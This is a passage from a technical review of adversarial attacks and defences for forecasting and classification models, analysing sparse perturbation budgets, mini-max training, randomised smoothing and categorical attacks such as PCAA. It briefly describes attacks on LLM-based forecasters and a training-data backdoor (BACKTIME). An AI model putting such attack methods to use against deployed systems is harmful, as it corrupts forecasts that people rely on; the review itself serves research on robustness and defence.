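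Low figures like these can make a model look robust when the attack is poorly suited to it. On all eight datasets, SimBA, a random search that needs no gradients, harmed TimeMoE's forecasts more than gradient descent did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradient.

Liu and Jiang, in *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, set a hard limit on the number of altered time steps and search for them with subspace pursuit, a method for finding sparse solutions to optimisation problems. They report that changing 10% of the input significantly degraded the forecasts of several systems, including TimeGPT and a forecaster that runs on GPT-4. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (2025) trains a model to imitate an existing sparse attack, so that the attacker sends the target far fewer queries.

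The nearest parallel to attacks that choose among series is in road traffic forecasting. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) describes an attack that uses gradients to score the sensors in a road network and alters 10% of them, choosing again as conditions change. Changing the recorded speeds by less than 50% cut forecasting accuracy at those sensors by 60.4% in the morning peak. Accuracy at neighbouring sensors fell by up to about 47%, because the model passes information along the network. This supports, on a different kind of model, Liu and colleagues' main finding that an attacker can spoil a forecast by altering other series.

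*BACKTIME* (2024) attacks the training data. The attacker plants a hidden pattern in a small subset of the series, and the trained forecaster responds to that pattern.

### Training the forecaster against the sparse layer

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training so that it learns to give good answers on altered inputs. The usual version is slow because it runs a multi-step attack on every batch of training examples. With a sparse layer, the developer can instead train one attacker for the whole dataset. Given any history, this attacker outputs a distribution over perturbations, and each attack takes a single draw from it. Liu and colleagues call their method the mini-max defence.

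Let x be a history, y the true future and δ a perturbation from the sparse layer. The method uses two quantities:

ℓ_g = E[‖y′ − y‖²], the expected squared error of a forecast y′ that the model makes from x + δ,

ℓ_p = E[log p(y | x + δ)], the average log-probability that the model gives to the true future.

Training then repeats two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and adjust the sparse layer to raise ℓ_g.
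2. Hold the sparse layer fixed and adjust the forecaster to raise ℓ_p.

Liu and colleagues write this as a single problem in which the sparse layer minimises ℓ_p − ℓ_g and the forecaster maximises it. Under that formula each side would work on both terms, but in the algorithm each works on only one, so their aims conflict but are not exact opposites. A change to the sparse layer that raises the squared error doesn't always lower the log-probability by a matching amount, and no single quantity measures the procedure's progress.

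The defender doesn't know the future attacker's budget or target. Liu and colleagues therefore fix k at 5 for training and let the sparse layer alter any of the ten series, including the one that the real attacker will target but isn't allowed to alter. The training attack is also meant to worsen all the forecasts at once, whereas the real attacker wants to move a single forecast to a chosen value. Liu and colleagues again don't name a gradient estimator for the gates, so the training attacker may not have learned which series to change.

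*Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (2023) fills this gap for road networks. It treats choosing which sensors to attack during training as a combinatorial problem and solves it with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a gradient through the selection. Because the selected sensors keep changing, the forecaster can lose its robustness to earlier attacks. To prevent this, the method also trains the forecaster to keep its outputs close to its earlier ones.

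### Training and forecasting with noise

Liu and colleagues compare the mini-max defence with two simpler ones. Data augmentation multiplies each past value in the training data by 1 plus a random number with standard deviation σ = 0.1. Randomised smoothing uses a model trained in the same way, but when forecasting it also makes many noisy copies of the history and averages the forecasts from them.

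The table gives the wQL under the random attack for two values of k.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Data augmentation | Randomised smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | None | 0.2283 | 0.1573 | 0.1529 | 0.1837 |
| Traffic | k = 3 | 0.2219 | 0.2564 | 0.2467 | 0.1714 |
| Traffic | k = 9 | 0.4075 | 0.3544 | 0.3376 | 0.1911 |
| Electricity | None | 0.2909 | 0.2374 | 0.2237 | 0.2342 |
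| Electricity | k = 3 | 0.7245 | 0.5738 | 0.4581 | 0.8079 |
| Electricity | k = 9 | 1.0317 | 0.8139 | 0.8919 | 0.6466 |
| Taxi | None | 1.2118 | 1.2526 | 1.2241 | 1.0481 |
| Taxi | k = 3 | 1.5659 | 1.5446 | 1.5567 | 1.3940 |
| Taxi | k = 9 | 2.4815 | 2.1159 | 2.2400 | 1.4921 |
| Wiki | None | 0.1748 | 0.0837 | 0.0828 | 0.2376 |
| Wiki | k = 3 | 0.4080 | 0.3104 | 0.2255 | 0.2549 |
| Wiki | k = 9 | 0.8463 | 0.5140 | 0.2745 | 0.2909 |

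Mini-max training did best on Traffic. At k = 9 the attack raised the defended model's error by only 4%, compared with 78% for the undefended model. This may be because the training made the model rely less on other series. If so, the natural comparison is a model such as DeepAR, which forecasts each series from its own past, so indirect attacks cannot affect it. Liu and colleagues do not include such a model among the defences, so it is unclear whether mini-max training is better than forecasting each series separately.

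On Electricity, mini-max training made the forecaster more vulnerable to attacks on only a few series. At k = 3 the error was 0.8079, against 0.7245 with no defence. At k = 1 all three defences did worse than no defence. Perhaps training against attacks on about five series at a time rarely includes a strong attack on one or two, but mini-max training has no such weakness at small k on Traffic.

On Wiki, the mini-max model's error on clean data was 36% higher than the undefended model's and almost three times that of randomised smoothing. Under the random attack, smoothing was about as good as mini-max training at most values of k, so there was little reason to accept the higher clean error. Under the deterministic attack, mini-max training did clearly better from k = 3 upwards, with an error of 0.2185 at k = 9 against 0.4451 for smoothing.

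Training with noise reduced the error on clean data on three of the four datasets, and halved it on Wiki, so some of these models' apparent robustness is better forecasting. On Traffic, the attack with k = 9 multiplied the smoothed model's error by 2.2 and the undefended model's by 1.8, though the smoothed model was still more accurate under attack. Averaging over noisy forecasts added little to training with noise, except on Wiki under the random attack. Larger noise didn't reliably help either, as none of the values tested on Electricity (σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) was best at every k.

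This is unsurprising, because the noise typically changes a past value by about 10%, while the attacker may change it by up to half the largest value in the history. The formal guarantee for smoothing is also too weak to be useful at this scale. Liu and colleagues prove that a perturbation δ can change any cumulative probability of the smoothed forecast by at most (√n/σ) × ‖δ‖_F, where ‖δ‖_F is the Frobenius norm of δ. With n = 10, σ = 0.1 and the largest past value scaled to 1, changing a single reading by the maximum of 0.5 gives a bound of 15.8, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

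A sharper proof would not make the theorem's guarantee useful, because even the best general bound for Gaussian noise, 2Φ(‖δ‖_F/2σ) − 1, allows a difference of 0.99 for that one reading. The theorem also assumes noise of the same size on every value, but the experiments scale the noise to each value.

### How far to trust the defended results

On Electricity, the mini-max model's error falls from 0.8079 at k = 3 to 0.6466 at k = 9. A larger attack budget should not lower a defended model's error, because any attack allowed at k = 3 is also allowed at k = 9. Unless the drop is sampling noise, the attack used at k = 9 was not the strongest available, and an attacker with that budget could raise the error to at least 0.8079. The improvement over no defence at k = 9 would then be at most 22%, rather than the 37% calculated from the published figures.

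The benefit of mini-max training also depended on the type of attack. On Taxi at k = 9, it cut the error by 40% under the random attack but by only 13% under the deterministic attack. On Electricity the figures were 37% and 9%. The forecaster had trained against random perturbations from a sparse layer, so it may have learned to resist random attacks in particular. On Traffic and Wiki it resisted both kinds about equally well.

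The choice of error measure can reverse a result. Under the deterministic attack on Electricity with k = 5, mini-max training lowered the wQL from 0.5770 to 0.5273 but raised the average relative error of the mean forecast from 0.75 to 0.96. It raised this relative error at every k from 3 upwards.

The mini-max defence also failed on Informer. With a 24-hour horizon and k = 9, the deterministic attack produced a mean squared error of 2.18 on the mini-max model, 1.31 on the undefended model and 0.81 on the smoothed model. With a 168-hour horizon, the mini-max model was the best of the four only at k = 9, by a small margin.

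Other evidence that adversarial training helps forecasting models comes mostly from attacks that can change every input. Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, report that adversarial training reduced the error by 72% on electricity data and 95% on hard-disk data. These results do not show how well it works when the attacker must choose a subset of inputs to change.

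### Training image classifiers on a hard budget

Researchers have tested adversarial training against sparse attacks much more thoroughly for image classifiers than for forecasting models. Zhong and Liu train classifiers against their Sparse-PGD attack, which changes at most a fixed number of pixels in each image. Earlier classifiers trained with Croce and Hein's projected gradient descent resisted strong sparse attacks poorly.

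Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, compare several versions on CIFAR-10, letting the attacker change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels at test time. They measure robustness with Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-PGD with a black-box attack (one that queries the model without seeing its parameters).

| Training method | Attack steps per update | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
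|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with extra smoothing | 20 | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The first method, sAT, trains only on attacked images. sTRADES balances the loss on clean images against the loss on attacked ones. For the attacked images, it uses the model's prediction on the clean image as the correct answer. This prediction is a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes instead of putting it all on one. The extra smoothing adds random noise to the training images and uses further soft labels averaged from the model's past predictions. Fast-LS-l0 combines all of these with a single-step attack.

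Training on a hard budget thus makes classifiers much more robust. Croce and Hein could make ordinary classifiers mislabel nearly every image by changing a handful of pixels, while the most robust model trained this way still classifies about two thirds of images correctly when an attacker changes 20 pixels, or 2% of the image. But it fails on the remaining third, and it is less accurate on clean images than plain sTRADES.

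Without the smoothing, training sAT with a one-step attack drops its accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack from 36.2% to zero. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues applied the one-step attack to a classifier trained this way and scaled the changes from zero to full strength. The classifier was right on 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images with the full one-step attack, and its accuracy was at least 69% at every strength they tried. The main problem was therefore the attack's poor choice of pixels, not the magnitude of its changes. The classifier learned to handle changes at those pixels without becoming robust to changes elsewhere. Remedies that other researchers had designed for badly chosen magnitudes did not solve this.

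The mini-max defence carries a similar risk. Its forecaster is trained against only the perturbations that the sparse layer draws, so if the layer chooses series poorly, the forecaster may learn to resist the wrong perturbations. A mild case of this could explain the gap between the two attacks on Taxi and Electricity, though other explanations are possible.

The image results also show that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The 20-step sAT classifier kept about 75% accuracy against Sparse-PGD, the attack it had trained on, but only 36.2% against a black-box random search. Liu and colleagues tested their defences with two gradient-based attacks and no black-box attack. They also report no exhaustive search over subsets, which would have been feasible with only nine candidate series.

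## When an average budget can stand in for a hard one

Liu and colleagues compare a deterministic attack under a hard budget with a random attack under an average one. Counting is enough to find how often a single draw of the random attack exceeds k, but the attacker's gain from exceeding it depends on how the damage grows as more series change.

Whether an average limit is enough depends on what the limit represents. It is enough if every altered series costs the attacker money and the attacker strikes many times. An attacker who alters each of ten series with probability ½ in each of 100 attacks alters about 500 series in total, with a standard deviation of about 16. But if an alarm sounds whenever more than five series look odd at once, an attack that alters six fails, even if another alters only four.

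### How often a draw exceeds the budget

In the sparse layer, series i has the inclusion probability

r_i = k√γ_i / √(n(γ_1 + … + γ_n)),

so the probabilities add up to at most k, and to exactly k when they are all equal. With ten series and k = 5, equal parameters give every gate a probability of ½. Of the 1,024 equally likely masks, 386 have more than five ones, so ten such gates exceed the budget in 37.7% of draws. The attack then sets the target's row to zero, which leaves nine gates and brings the figure down to 25.4%.

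Gates with unequal probabilities exceed the budget less often. With five gates at 0.9 and five at 0.1, the average is still 5, but only 26.9% of draws have more than five ones. Hoeffding proved that equal probabilities are the worst case for any set of independent gates whose average is at most k. Adding gates without changing the average makes little difference. With 370 gates of equal probability and an average of 5, about 38% of draws exceed the budget.

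When the gates are independent, the attacker can compute the chance of exceeding k exactly, without listing all 2ⁿ masks. The attacker starts with no gates, where the number of ones is zero with probability 1, and adds one gate at a time. After adding a gate with inclusion probability r, the new probability of t ones is (1 − r) times the old probability of t ones plus r times the old probability of t − 1 ones. Bu, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*, obtain the same distribution with a Fourier transform. The chance of exceeding k is a smooth function of the inclusion probabilities, so an attacker could penalise it directly during training.

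Bu and colleagues prefer to penalise the expected size of the violation because this worked better in practice than penalising its probability. A mask with ten ones then gets a larger penalty than a mask with six. Ten gates at ½ exceed a budget of five by 0.6 inputs on average, counting draws within budget as zero, and by 1.6 on average in the draws that exceed it.

### Lowering the average to protect the hard budget

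Liu and colleagues remark that an attacker can keep most draws within k by training with a smaller average budget, ck, where c is between 0 and 1. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction c of draws then have more than k ones. The number of ones is never negative, so if more than a fraction c of draws exceeded k, those draws alone would push the average above ck.

This guarantee requires a much lower average than necessary. To hold violations to 10% at k = 5, the attacker has to lower the average from 5 to 0.5. Ten equal gates would then each be on in one draw out of twenty, and 60% of draws would change nothing. The actual chance of exceeding five would be about three in a million, far below the allowed 10%. By an exact binomial calculation, ten equal gates can have an average of about 3.5 and still exceed five in only 10% of draws. By Hoeffding's theorem, this average is safe for ten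 unequal gates too.

Markov's inequality asks for so much because it allows for any dependence between the gates. An attacker who changes six series together in one draw out of ten, and none otherwise, has an average of only 0.6 and still breaks the budget 10% of the time. The gates of the sparse layer are independent, and a Chernoff bound makes use of this. Let S be the number of ones and μ its average. For any number a greater than μ,

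P(S ≥ a) ≤ e^(a − μ) × (μ/a)^a.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to e^(λS) instead of S, which gives large counts much more weight. For independent gates, the average of e^(λS) is the product of the factors 1 + r_i(e^λ − 1), which is at most e^(μ(e^λ − 1)). Choosing e^λ = a/μ gives the bound. The probabilities r_i can differ between gates, because the bound depends on them only through the average count μ.

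Exceeding k = 5 means S is at least 6, so a = 6. If violations must stay below 10%, the Chernoff bound allows an average of about 2.15, which is about four times what Markov's inequality allows but still well below the exact figure. The advantage over Markov's inequality grows with the budget. At k = 50, the Chernoff bound allows an average of about 37, compared with 5 under Markov's inequality.

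### What the attacker gains by exceeding k

Let V(j) be the greatest damage that an attacker can do by changing at most j inputs, with the best choice of inputs and magnitudes. Suppose a random attack changes exactly j inputs with probability q_j. Its expected damage is at most Σ q_j V(j), and the average budget requires that Σ j q_j ≤ k. The strongest attack with an average budget therefore solves

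maximise Σ q_j V(j), subject to Σ q_j = 1, Σ j q_j ≤ k and every q_j ≥ 0.

If the points (j, V(j)) are plotted on a graph, a string stretched tightly over the top of them traces the concave envelope of V, the lowest concave curve that passes through or above every point. The height of this curve at k is the greatest expected damage.

Suppose V(n) is the value of the best attack on n inputs, and its concave envelope is the smallest concave function that is never below V. If the envelope is straight between a and b, the counts on either side of k where it touches V, the attacker can reach the envelope's value at k by randomizing. The attacker uses the best attack on b inputs with probability (k − a)/(b − a) and the best attack on a inputs otherwise, so the average number of changed inputs is exactly k. The attacker's gain over the hard budget is the difference between the envelope and V at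 k, which is zero if they touch there.

In the earlier two-input example, changing zero, one or two inputs does damage of 0, 1 or 4, so a hard budget of k = 1 allows damage of at most 1. With an average budget of one, independent gates do best when both are set to ½, which gives an expected damage of 1.5. A single fair coin that switches both inputs on or off together gives an expected damage of 2, which is the height of the envelope at that budget.

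With more inputs, independent gates can fall much further short of the most damage an average budget allows. Suppose that changing j of nine inputs does damage j², and that k = 3. Under the hard budget, the most damage possible is 9. Nine independent gates, each open with probability ⅓, do 11 on average, because the mean of a squared count is the count's squared mean plus its variance, 9 + 2. Changing all nine inputs in a third of draws and none in the rest does 27 on average.

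The average budget doesn't make the search easy, either. To reach the envelope, the attacker still has to find the best attacks on a and b inputs, which is the original problem of choosing a subset. The most damage that correlated gates can do with given inclusion probabilities is called the concave closure. Dughmi (2009), in *Submodular Functions*, reports that maximising it under an average budget is APX-hard even for some simple damage functions, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best value in every case. Liu and colleagues list avoiding an NP-hard problem as an advantage of the random attack, but gradient descent avoids it only because it doesn't guarantee finding the best attack.

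### The Traffic results under an average budget

The published results on Traffic show a clear case where an average budget would help. The deterministic attack gives a wQL of 0.215 with k = 3 and 0.464 with k = 9. At k = 9, it alters all eight permitted series.

Suppose the attacker uses this eight-series attack on a random third of the test cases. The attacker then alters 2.67 series on average, within an average budget of 3. The attack doesn't affect the denominator of the wQL, so the expected wQL is the weighted average of the results without and with the attack, ⅔ × 0.2283 + ⅓ × 0.4635 ≈ 0.307. That is 43% higher than under the hard budget, using only perturbations that the deterministic attack had already found. Attacking three eighths of the cases would use the whole budget and raise the expected wQL to 0.317.

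The table shows the same calculation for the other datasets. Each mixture combines published results of the deterministic attack in the proportions that do the most damage while keeping the average number of altered series at 3.

| Dataset | Deterministic, at most 3 series | Deterministic, mixed to average 3 | Random, k = 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.215 | 0.317 | 0.222 | Eight series in 3/8 of cases, otherwise none |
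| Electricity | 0.456 | 0.466 | 0.725 | Nine series in 1/3 of cases, otherwise none |
| Wiki | 0.277 | 0.339 | 0.408 | Nine series in 1/4 of cases, otherwise one |
| Taxi | 1.639 | 1.709 | 1.566 | Seven series in 3/7 of cases, otherwise none |

On Electricity, the damage from the deterministic attack grows almost linearly, so mixing adds very little. The looser budget alone therefore seems to explain hardly any of the random attack's large lead there. Better magnitudes, or changes that exceed the cap, more likely explain it. On Wiki, mixing closes nearly half of the gap between the two attacks. On Traffic and Taxi, the mixture does more damage than the random attack, and on Traffic it also does so at k = 1, 5 and 7.

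These mixtures give only a lower limit on what an average budget allows, since the deterministic attack may not have found the strongest perturbation for each k. Also, neither attack minimises the wQL itself. Still, a higher wQL at the same k doesn't show that the random attack chooses better series. A fair test would put both attacks under the same rule. The random attacker could discard any mask with more than k ones and draw again, or the deterministic attacker could mix its attacks as in the table.

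The sparse layer can't produce every attack that the average budget allows. Its gates are independent, so it can't switch all the series on or off together. The formula for r_i also makes the squares of the ten inclusion probabilities add up to k²/n. At k = 3 this sum is 0.9, but an attack that always alters the same three series, which the average budget allows, would require a sum of 3. If the sparse layer concentrates equally on three series, it alters each in only 55% of draws. This limit may partly explain why it did less damage than the deterministic attack on Taxi.

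The same restriction makes the results at k = 1 surprising. The squares then add up to 0.1, so no series can be on in more than 32% of draws, and at least 37% of draws must change nothing. Yet the random attack with k = 1 did more damage than the deterministic one on all four datasets. On Electricity it raised the average wQL by 0.146, so the increase must have averaged at least 0.23 in the draws that changed anything. The deterministic attack, which alters one series every time, raised it by only 0.056. Either the random attack's perturbations were about four times as damaging or the code didn't follow the published formula.

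### When the looser budget gains nothing

If the damage is additive, so that each changed input i adds a fixed amount w_i, the expected damage is Σ w_i r_i, where r_i is the probability that input i is changed. Correlation between the gates does not affect this sum. No attack with an average budget of k can do more expected damage than always changing the k inputs with the largest w_i, so an average budget can replace a hard one without giving the attacker any advantage.

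The damage is submodular if it has diminishing returns: adding an input to a larger set of changed inputs never adds more damage than adding it to a smaller set contained in the larger one. This assumption is weaker than additivity, and it still removes the advantage of exceeding k, provided that the gates are independent. The proof is a procedure called pipage rounding, which turns any set of inclusion probabilities into a single mask without reducing the damage:

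1. Pick two gates whose probabilities are both strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Consider raising one probability and lowering the other by the same amount t, which leaves the average number of ones unchanged. The expected damage is a quadratic function of t. Its t² coefficient is minus the interaction between the two inputs, meaning the extra damage from changing both beyond the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the other gates. Submodularity makes this interaction zero or negative, so the curve is straight or bends upwards, and its highest point is at one end.
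3. Move to the better end, where at least one of the two probabilities has become 0 or 1.
4. Repeat until at most one fractional probability remains, and set it to 0 or 1, whichever does more damage.

If the average number of ones in the random mask was at most a whole number k, the final mask has at most k ones. It does at least as much damage as the random attack did on average, so no set of independent gates within this average budget can exceed V(k).

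*On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (2022) credits the technique to Ageev and Sviridenko. According to *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization* (2025), Calinescu and colleagues proposed the algorithm for submodular functions under matroid constraints. These constraints are a family of rules about which sets are allowed, and "at most k inputs" is one of the simplest. They applied the algorithm to functions that never fall as the set grows, but *Symmetry and approximability of submodular maximization problems* (2011) notes that the proof works without this property. That matters for an attack with fixed magnitudes, because altering a second series may partly cancel the first one's effect on the forecast.

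Whether the damage is submodular can depend on how the attacker measures it. In the two-input example, each change shifts the forecast by 1 and the damage is the square of the total shift, so returns increase. If the attacker instead wants to shift the forecast by 2 and minimises the squared distance from that goal, as in Liu and colleagues' loss J, returns diminish. The loss is 4 with neither input changed, 1 with one changed and 0 with both changed, so the first change reduces it by 3 and the second by 1. With k = 1, always changing one input reduces the loss by 3, compared with an average of 2.5 for two independent gates at ½ and 2 for the all-or-nothing coin.

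More generally, if each series shifts the expected forecast by its own fixed amount, random gates add their variance to J, which works against the attacker. Training on J would then push the inclusion probabilities towards 0 and 1, as far as the sparse layer's formula allows. In the mini-max defence, the sparse layer is instead trained to raise the squared error of the forecast, so the same variance helps. A real forecaster can combine series in ways that are far from additive, so neither tendency is certain.

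### Correlated gates under diminishing returns

Submodularity doesn't remove the advantage of correlated gates. Suppose altering a series spoils the forecast for certain hours, and the damage is the number of distinct hours spoiled, out of 12. Series B spoils hours 1 to 4, C spoils 5 to 8, and D spoils 9 to 12. Series A spoils hours 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The damage is submodular, as in every set-coverage problem, because an hour that is already spoiled can't count again.

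The best single series is A, so V(1) = 5 hours spoiled. The best pair gives V(2) = 8, and B, C and D together spoil all 12 hours, so V(3) = 12. The third input adds 4 hours to the best total and the second adds only 3, even though every individual series has diminishing returns. This happens because the best set of three doesn't include A. With k = 2, an attacker who alters A in half of draws and B, C and D in the other half changes two series and spoils 8.5 hours on average, whereas independent gates can spoil at most 8.

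If the damage is submodular and never falls as the attacker changes more inputs, independent gates can do at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the damage that the best correlated gates do with the same inclusion probabilities. Since independent gates can't beat the hard budget here, an average budget allows at most 58% more damage than a hard one, however the gates are correlated. This limit doesn't apply to the example with damage j², where the gain was threefold, because each additional input there adds more damage than the last.

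Dughmi's survey also shows that when the damage is submodular, the worst correlation for the attacker is a chain, in which every possible mask contains all the smaller ones. No other distribution with the same inclusion probabilities does less damage on average. When every input has the same inclusion probability, the chain is the all-or-nothing coin.

This gives a way to test the Traffic results. Attacking all eight permitted series in three eighths of cases gives a wQL of 0.317. If the damage were submodular, attacking a random three of the eight each time, with the same perturbations, would do at least as much damage on average, because each series would still have a three-eighths chance of being attacked. At least one fixed group of three would therefore reach 0.317 on average, but the deterministic attack reached only 0.215 with three series. Either the damage on Traffic isn't submodular,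 and series need to change together to have much effect, or keeping the largest rows selected a poor group. There are only 56 groups of three, so a researcher could try them all.

### Getting a single mask back from the distribution

An attacker who needs to respect a hard budget can also train a distribution and then convert it into one mask. Researchers in combinatorial optimisation have proved guarantees for this approach. In *Erdős Goes Neural* (Karalias and Loukas, 2020), a neural network assigns an inclusion probability to every node of a graph, and independent gates select a set of nodes. The network is trained on the loss

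ℓ = E[f(S)] + β × P(S breaks the constraint),

where f(S) is the cost of the selected set S. The cost must never be negative, and the penalty β must be larger than the highest possible cost.

By their first theorem, a single draw from the trained distribution has probability at least t of both satisfying the constraint and having a loss below ℓ/(1 − t). Suppose an attacker's loss never exceeds 0.9 and averages 0.2, and 10% of draws exceed the budget. With β = 1, ℓ is 0.3. Setting t = ½ then guarantees that at least half of all draws stay within the budget and have a loss below 0.6.

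The theorem as stated requires only that ℓ be less than β, but its proof needs ℓ/(1 − t) to be at most β. Without this stronger condition, the claim can fail. For example, if the cost is always zero, β is 1 and half of all draws break the constraint, then ℓ is ½. With t = 0.9, the theorem as stated would imply that 90% of draws satisfy the constraint, but only half do.

To get a single mask, Karalias and Loukas set the gates one at a time. For each gate, they compare the expected penalised loss with it on and with it off, given the gates already fixed, and keep the setting with the lower loss. The expected loss never rises, so the final mask has a penalised loss of at most ℓ. If ℓ is less than β, the mask must satisfy the constraint, because breaking it would make the loss at least β.

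The two-input example shows why the penalty is necessary. If both probabilities start at ½ and we fix the gates one at a time to keep the damage high, both gates end up on. This does damage 4 but exceeds a hard budget of one input. We can instead minimize 4 minus the damage, plus a penalty of 5 for changing both inputs. This loss is 4 − r_1 − r_2 + 3r_1r_2, which starts at 3.75. Switching gate 1 off lowers it to 3.5, and then switching gate 2 on lowers it to 3. The resulting mask changes one input and does damage 1, the most possible under the hard budget.

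Karalias and Loukas tested the method on finding large cliques, groups of nodes that are all connected to one another, and it returned a valid clique every time. Two neural methods trained on penalised continuous versions of the problem broke the constraint on 78% and 85% of graphs from Twitter.

Karalias and Loukas's second theorem is closer to an average budget. It applies to constraints that keep a weighted count between two limits, and it rescales the probabilities so that the expected count lies halfway between them. For a budget of at most k, this means lowering the average to k/2. The theorem then limits the chance of a violation to 2e^(−k²/(2n)), where n is the number of inputs. With k = 5 and n = 10 this bound is 57%, although the true chance is about 2% when all gates have the same probability. With k = 5 and n = 370 the bound is above 100%, so it is useless. It becomes useful when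 k² is much larger than 2n. For example, it is 1.3% for k = 100 and n = 1,000. Even then, Karalias and Loukas say that fixing the gates one at a time under this method can guarantee either a low objective value or a valid set, but not both.

Bu and colleagues strengthen the conversion to a single mask. At each step, they set to 0 or 1 whichever gate lowers the objective most. They prove that this can always reach a single mask that is no worse than the starting distribution and can't be improved by changing any one gate. The proof requires the objective to be entry-wise concave, meaning that replacing a gate's probability with a random 0 or 1 never raises the objective on average. They also prove that the expected value of any function of independent gates is entry-wise concave. The final mask satisfies the budget if the cost is never negative and the starting objective is smaller than the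 penalty for exceeding the budget by one.

These guarantees would be hard to use against a forecasting model. On many graph problems, a simple formula gives the expected cost exactly. For a neural forecaster, the attacker would have to run the model on every mask, just as they would to compute the exact gradient. With nine candidate series, 382 of the 512 masks have at most five ones, and an attacker who can run the model on all of these can pick the best one directly. With hundreds of series, the attacker has to estimate the expected cost from samples, and a large enough error can set a gate to the wrong value. Liu and colleagues' algorithm includes neither the penalty nor the conversion, so neither guarantee covers the perturbation it returns.

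An attacker can also avoid the average budget and enforce the hard limit directly. In *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning*, Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues (2024) minimise a loss that they can only estimate from samples, and name adversarial attacks as one application. After each noisy gradient step they keep only the K largest entries by magnitude, so every intermediate solution obeys the hard limit. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, but this can be a weak guarantee when the number of entries is limited. The weakest kind of stationary point requires only that no small adjustment to the chosen entries lowers the loss. With K = 1, an attacker could settle on the second of two inputs even when the gradient for the first is large, because using the first would mean giving up the second. Bergamaschi and colleagues use a stronger condition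 that also compares the gradients of unused entries with the magnitudes of those in use, which rules out some of these poor choices.

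## Learned attack distributions for words, categories and graph edges

A forecasting attack adds a number to an input. This isn't possible for many inputs, such as words in a review or event types in a computer's log, which can only be replaced by other words or event types. The attacker still has to choose which inputs to change, but must also choose a replacement for each from a list. Both choices are discrete, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust them.

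### One distribution per feature

In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, Xu, He and colleagues (2023) give each feature its own probability distribution over its d possible categories. Their attack, PCAA, draws each feature's category independently. A feature counts as changed if the drawn category differs from the original, so leaving it unchanged is one of the d options.

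PCAA aims to maximise the model's expected loss while keeping the chance of more than k changes below a small δ. Neither the drawn categories nor the count of changes has a useful gradient, so Xu, He and colleagues replace both. For the categories they use Gumbel-softmax, whose samples are fractional mixtures. For the count they use cross-entropy. If r_i is the probability that feature i changes, the attack maximises

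E[loss] − λ × max(0, C − ζ), where C = Σ_i −log(1 − r_i).

The attacker pays a penalty at rate λ whenever C exceeds the threshold ζ.

For example, a feature might have four categories, with current value A and probabilities 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.05 each for C and D. The attacker adds random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability. If the noise is 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.4, the totals are −0.31, 0.30, −3.30 and −2.60. At temperature 1, the softmax of these totals is a mixture of 33% A, 61% B, 2% C and 3% D, and the attacker differentiates the loss through that mixture. At temperature 0.1, the sample is more than 99% B. A hard draw with the same noise picks B, which counts as one change. The feature changes with probability 0.4 and contributes −log 0.6 = 0.51 to the quantity C.

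### What the cross-entropy term guarantees

Since −log(1 − r) is at least r, C is at least the expected number of changes. An attacker who keeps C at or below k therefore meets the average budget.

C also limits how often a draw exceeds the budget. Suppose each feature receives a Poisson-distributed number of "hits" with mean −log(1 − r_i) and changes if it receives at least one, which happens with probability r_i. The number of changes can't exceed the total number of hits, which is Poisson with mean C. When C is 3.15, a Poisson count exceeds 5 in 10% of cases, so at most 10% of draws change more than five features.

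A limit on C implies a limit on the chance of exceeding k, but the converse is false, although Xu, He and colleagues treat the two limits as equivalent. Many distributions that respect the budget have a large C. For example, a feature that always changes contributes an infinite amount to C but adds only one change.

The term therefore encourages the attacker to spread changes over many features. Suppose an attacker with k = 5 changes each of five features with probability 0.9. The average is 4.5 changes, no draw exceeds the budget, and C is 11.5. Another attacker with the same budget changes each of 20 features with probability 0.225. The average is again 4.5, but 28% of draws exceed the budget, and C is 5.1. The attacker could avoid this distortion by instead penalising the sum of the r_i, which is already differentiable.

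The guarantee also depends on how the attack is implemented. A penalty discourages C from exceeding ζ but doesn't prevent it. The published algorithm also optimises unnormalised weights, so the attacker must rescale them to add up to 1 before computing C. Otherwise, multiplying every weight of a feature by ten would lower the cross-entropy by 2.3 without making a change any less likely, because the Gumbel-softmax samples would stay the same.

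### Attacks on logs, news and genes

Xu, He and colleagues tested PCAA on three classifiers. The first processes intrusion-prevention logs (IPS) with 20 features and 1,103 categories per feature. The second processes AG's News articles character by character, with 70 possible replacements. The third processes gene fragments (Splice) with 60 positions and five categories.

The four baselines are search methods. Each ranks the features, either by trying replacements and recording the loss or by using the gradient, and selects the top k. It then either tries all combinations of replacements for those features or chooses replacements greedily, one feature at a time. The table gives success rates and average running times in seconds.

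| Data and budget | Loss ranking, all combinations | Loss ranking, greedy | Gradient ranking, all combinations | Gradient ranking, greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, k = 2 | 81.2% (2,028) | 71.3% (38) | 75.5% (1,022) | 63.7% (2) | 80.5% (14) |
| IPS, k = 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2% (43) | over 10 hours | 82.4% (5) | 96.6% (15) |
| AG's News, k = 4 | 83.1% (19,160) | 74.5% (16) | 79.2% (7,551) | 67.5% (0.6) | 84.7% (18) |
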